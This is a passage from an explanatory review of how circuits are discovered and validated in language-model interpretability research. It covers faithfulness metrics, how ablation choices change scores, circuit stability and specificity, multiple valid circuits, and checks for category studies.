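- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belonged to models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Both passed all three tests. In very small transformers, the circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none of the tests.

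Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. Still, both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, presumably because even circuits that large usually lacked some important edge.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

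One of their results casts doubt on necessity tests. When they replaced the outputs of removed components with values from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, possibly because removing only the circuit leaves in place components that oppose the right answer.

### How the method changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores, some above 100% or below 0%.

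The original test replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average, and kept the circuit's heads only at specified token positions. Cutting individual edges instead of replacing whole heads' outputs raised the score, with a median well above 100%. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, or ignoring token positions, tended to lower it. Averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

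The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.4. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.9/2.05, or 93%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages (85% and 400%) gives about 240%.

Some of these choices change which edges belong to the circuit. One Tracr model calculates what share of the preceding characters are x's. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of equal length. Swapping in the edge's value from another such prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the model needs. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under swapping. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier judged three search methods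 against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the swapping circuit as the standard and had all three methods score edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

For the prompt "Roses are a type of", the circuit must include the components that make the model predict a noun if everything outside the circuit is zero-ablated, but not if those outside activations are replaced with ones from a corrupted prompt that also calls for a noun.

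Since 2024, common standards such as the MIB benchmark have made comparisons between methods fairer, but a score still applies only to the chosen procedure.

Later work also explained why Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness on single prompts could reach tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that such scores usually occur where the full model's clean-versus-corrupted difference is close to zero. The faithfulness score is calculated by dividing by that difference, so a small discrepancy becomes an enormous percentage. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the difference was large, even though the percentages looked better there.

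### Does a second search find the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits that perform the IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search again on each one.

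When the dataset was redrawn from the original prompts, the resulting circuits had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones, though the paraphrasing figure excludes subject–verb agreement. Surprisingly, entirely new prompts changed the circuit less than redrawing the old ones did. One reason may be that a redrawn dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so it acts like a smaller sample.

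Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Some of the most striking disagreements between recovered circuits involve circuits that perform poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two greater-than circuits found with different ways of combining scores and replacing activations shared only three edges, but one had 10 edges and the other 28. The IOI circuits in the same comparison had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about whether accurate circuits are stable.

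Wu and colleagues show that a better estimate, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), can reduce the problem. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path between two prompts. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds the products. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1.8 in the first of two steps and to 2.0 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, whereas CEAP gives 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8, which is the true effect.

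The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG used four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about as faithful. The comparison excluded hypernyms because the existing dataset was too small.

### Can one circuit hide several mechanisms?

Better estimates don't help if different prompts use different edges. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs in one sentence, but patching it promoted singular verbs in another.

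This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. A possible explanation is that they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* examines this danger by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of -0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms.

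The researchers then ran one search on an equal mixture of the two tasks' prompts. The resulting circuit was no larger than the separate circuits, at 5% of the model's edges, yet its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the high faithfulness could easily mistake this mixture for a single mechanism.

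A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another variant of the same task. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that item but 0.27 for the eighth. The one-way results are ambiguous, because a circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one.

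To address this, they score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, it put the two variants mainly in different clusters, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

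Differences between prompts can also matter for the model's performance. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls a model's circuit stable if the same edges are important across different versions of a task, which is a property of the model rather than of the search. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, scored every edge in Gemma 2 2B on each type, and compared the rankings. The problems fell into about five families. Those with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The evidence is a correlation, but it suggests that some differences between circuits are real rather than noise from the search.

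### Is the circuit specific to its task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds two requirements to the usual tests. A circuit should be consistent, with the same parts recurring across prompts, and specific, so that removing it harms its own task more than other tasks.

The study covered six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then did the same with individual MLP neurons. All accuracy tests used 200 separate prompts. As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random components of the same type.

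The "specificity gap" in the table is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy loss when another task's circuit is removed. RelP is a variant of attribution patching.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
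| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and the neuron circuits were the reverse. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Most component circuits would still have passed an ordinary necessity test, because disabling them did more damage than the random control.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The average IoU between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task was 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

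The lack of specificity depends partly on the intervention. Li and Subramani set whole components to zero, which removes everything an MLP does. They got the same overall result when they used average values instead of zeros. Substituting values from a matched corrupted prompt would remove only what differs between the two prompts. An MLP could be essential to both addition and hypernyms and still carry different information for each.

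Low consistency among neurons is also not necessarily a problem for categories, since a model could reasonably use some neurons for flowers and others for vehicles. The relevant test is whether the same neurons recur across different flowers, and a single average over all categories doesn't measure that.

### Is there only one circuit to find?

Several candidates could remain even after all of these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fitted their activations.

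Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in harmless extra connections, so the number of distinct mechanisms could be much lower. Larger networks had more interpretations, but training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. A language model is much larger but also performs far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy network how common the problem is in practice.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two largely different circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to find the first, then trained another with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, an intersection over union of 4.1%. Both produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges were in every circuit.

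But those 11 edges seem to matter a great deal, because they were enough on their own to produce the right name over 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a single chain from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, were enough for 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of prompts. They could pass 80% only by searching separately on prompts with each of the two name orders.

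The three-edge circuit also shows that accuracy alone can establish little about the mechanism. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. The circuit keeps only the head's value input, so the head receives no information about where to attend and probably spreads its attention almost evenly. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. The circuit could therefore predict "Mary" without most of the steps that Wang and colleagues traced in the full model.

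Requiring circuits to match the model more closely leaves fewer alternatives, but it can still leave more than one. With another mask-training method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an IoU of 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution.

### What a circuit can still establish

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of several ways the model can do the task, and argue that its parts still affect the output. A researcher who finds route A in the rose example has learned something true about the model, as long as they don't claim it is the only route.

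Méloux and colleagues describe a more pragmatic defence: an explanation needs only to predict or control behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly in the dispute over whether patching a subspace can create the effect it finds. By this standard, the IOI circuit is useful because it correctly predicted that mentioning Mary a second time would cause GPT-2 small to make errors. The defence is weaker if predictions fail on new templates, as they did for the singular and plural verbs.

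Li and Subramani raise the possibility that shared components are a real finding rather than a defect. A model may generalise well partly because it reuses the same operations for many tasks. This is plausible, but a component that serves every task can help explain only how the model names flowers, not what distinguishes that task from others.

The most defensible claim is therefore that certain edges are enough to produce a behaviour on a specific kind of prompt, by a specific measure, when the rest of the model receives specific values. Further tests can extend the claim to other prompts or rule out other routes to the behaviour.

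### Checks for a study of categories

A study of categories should use separate word lists for finding a circuit and testing it. If a researcher finds a circuit using "roses" and "diamonds", the test should use other words, such as "tulips" and "rubies". A harder test would use a whole category that was left out of the search, such as vehicles. A circuit that works for new flowers but not for vehicles probably contains separate routes for particular categories.

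Repeated searches should also resample words instead of prompts. The animacy study's random samples of 500 pairs must have shared most of their verbs, so the high overlap between its circuits is little evidence that other verbs would give similar circuits. Drawing new sets of verbs would better test whether the circuits reach an IoU of 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

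Circuits also need to be tested across prompt templates. Hanna and colleagues used "diamonds, and other" in one study and "Roses are a type of" in another, but with different models. Finding a circuit for each wording in the same model, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts, would show whether the two wordings share a mechanism. Pooling the prompts before finding a circuit could merge two mechanisms into one circuit.

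Word frequency is another possible confound. If the flowers in a dataset are mostly common words and the gems mostly rare ones, a circuit could respond to frequency instead of category. The researcher can match the lists by frequency and add a control pair of prompts, one with a common flower and one with a rare flower. The category is the same in both, so an edge with a large effect on this pair probably responds to something other than category.

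To control for plausibility, the test answers should include both likely and unlikely words from the same category. For example, "engineer" and "dentist" both refer to people, but "engineer" is much more likely after "The bridge was inspected by the". A circuit for animacy should make both words more likely relative to "storm". If it does this only for "engineer", it may represent who inspects bridges rather than a general preference for people.

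Finally, the control suggested earlier for animacy, which tests another property of the same words, would also work for hypernyms. For roses and diamonds, it could use prompts about gardens and mines. If removing the hypernym circuit disrupts those answers as much as it disrupts the hypernym answers, the circuit may mainly identify the noun, and researchers would still need to find the step from "rose" to "flower".
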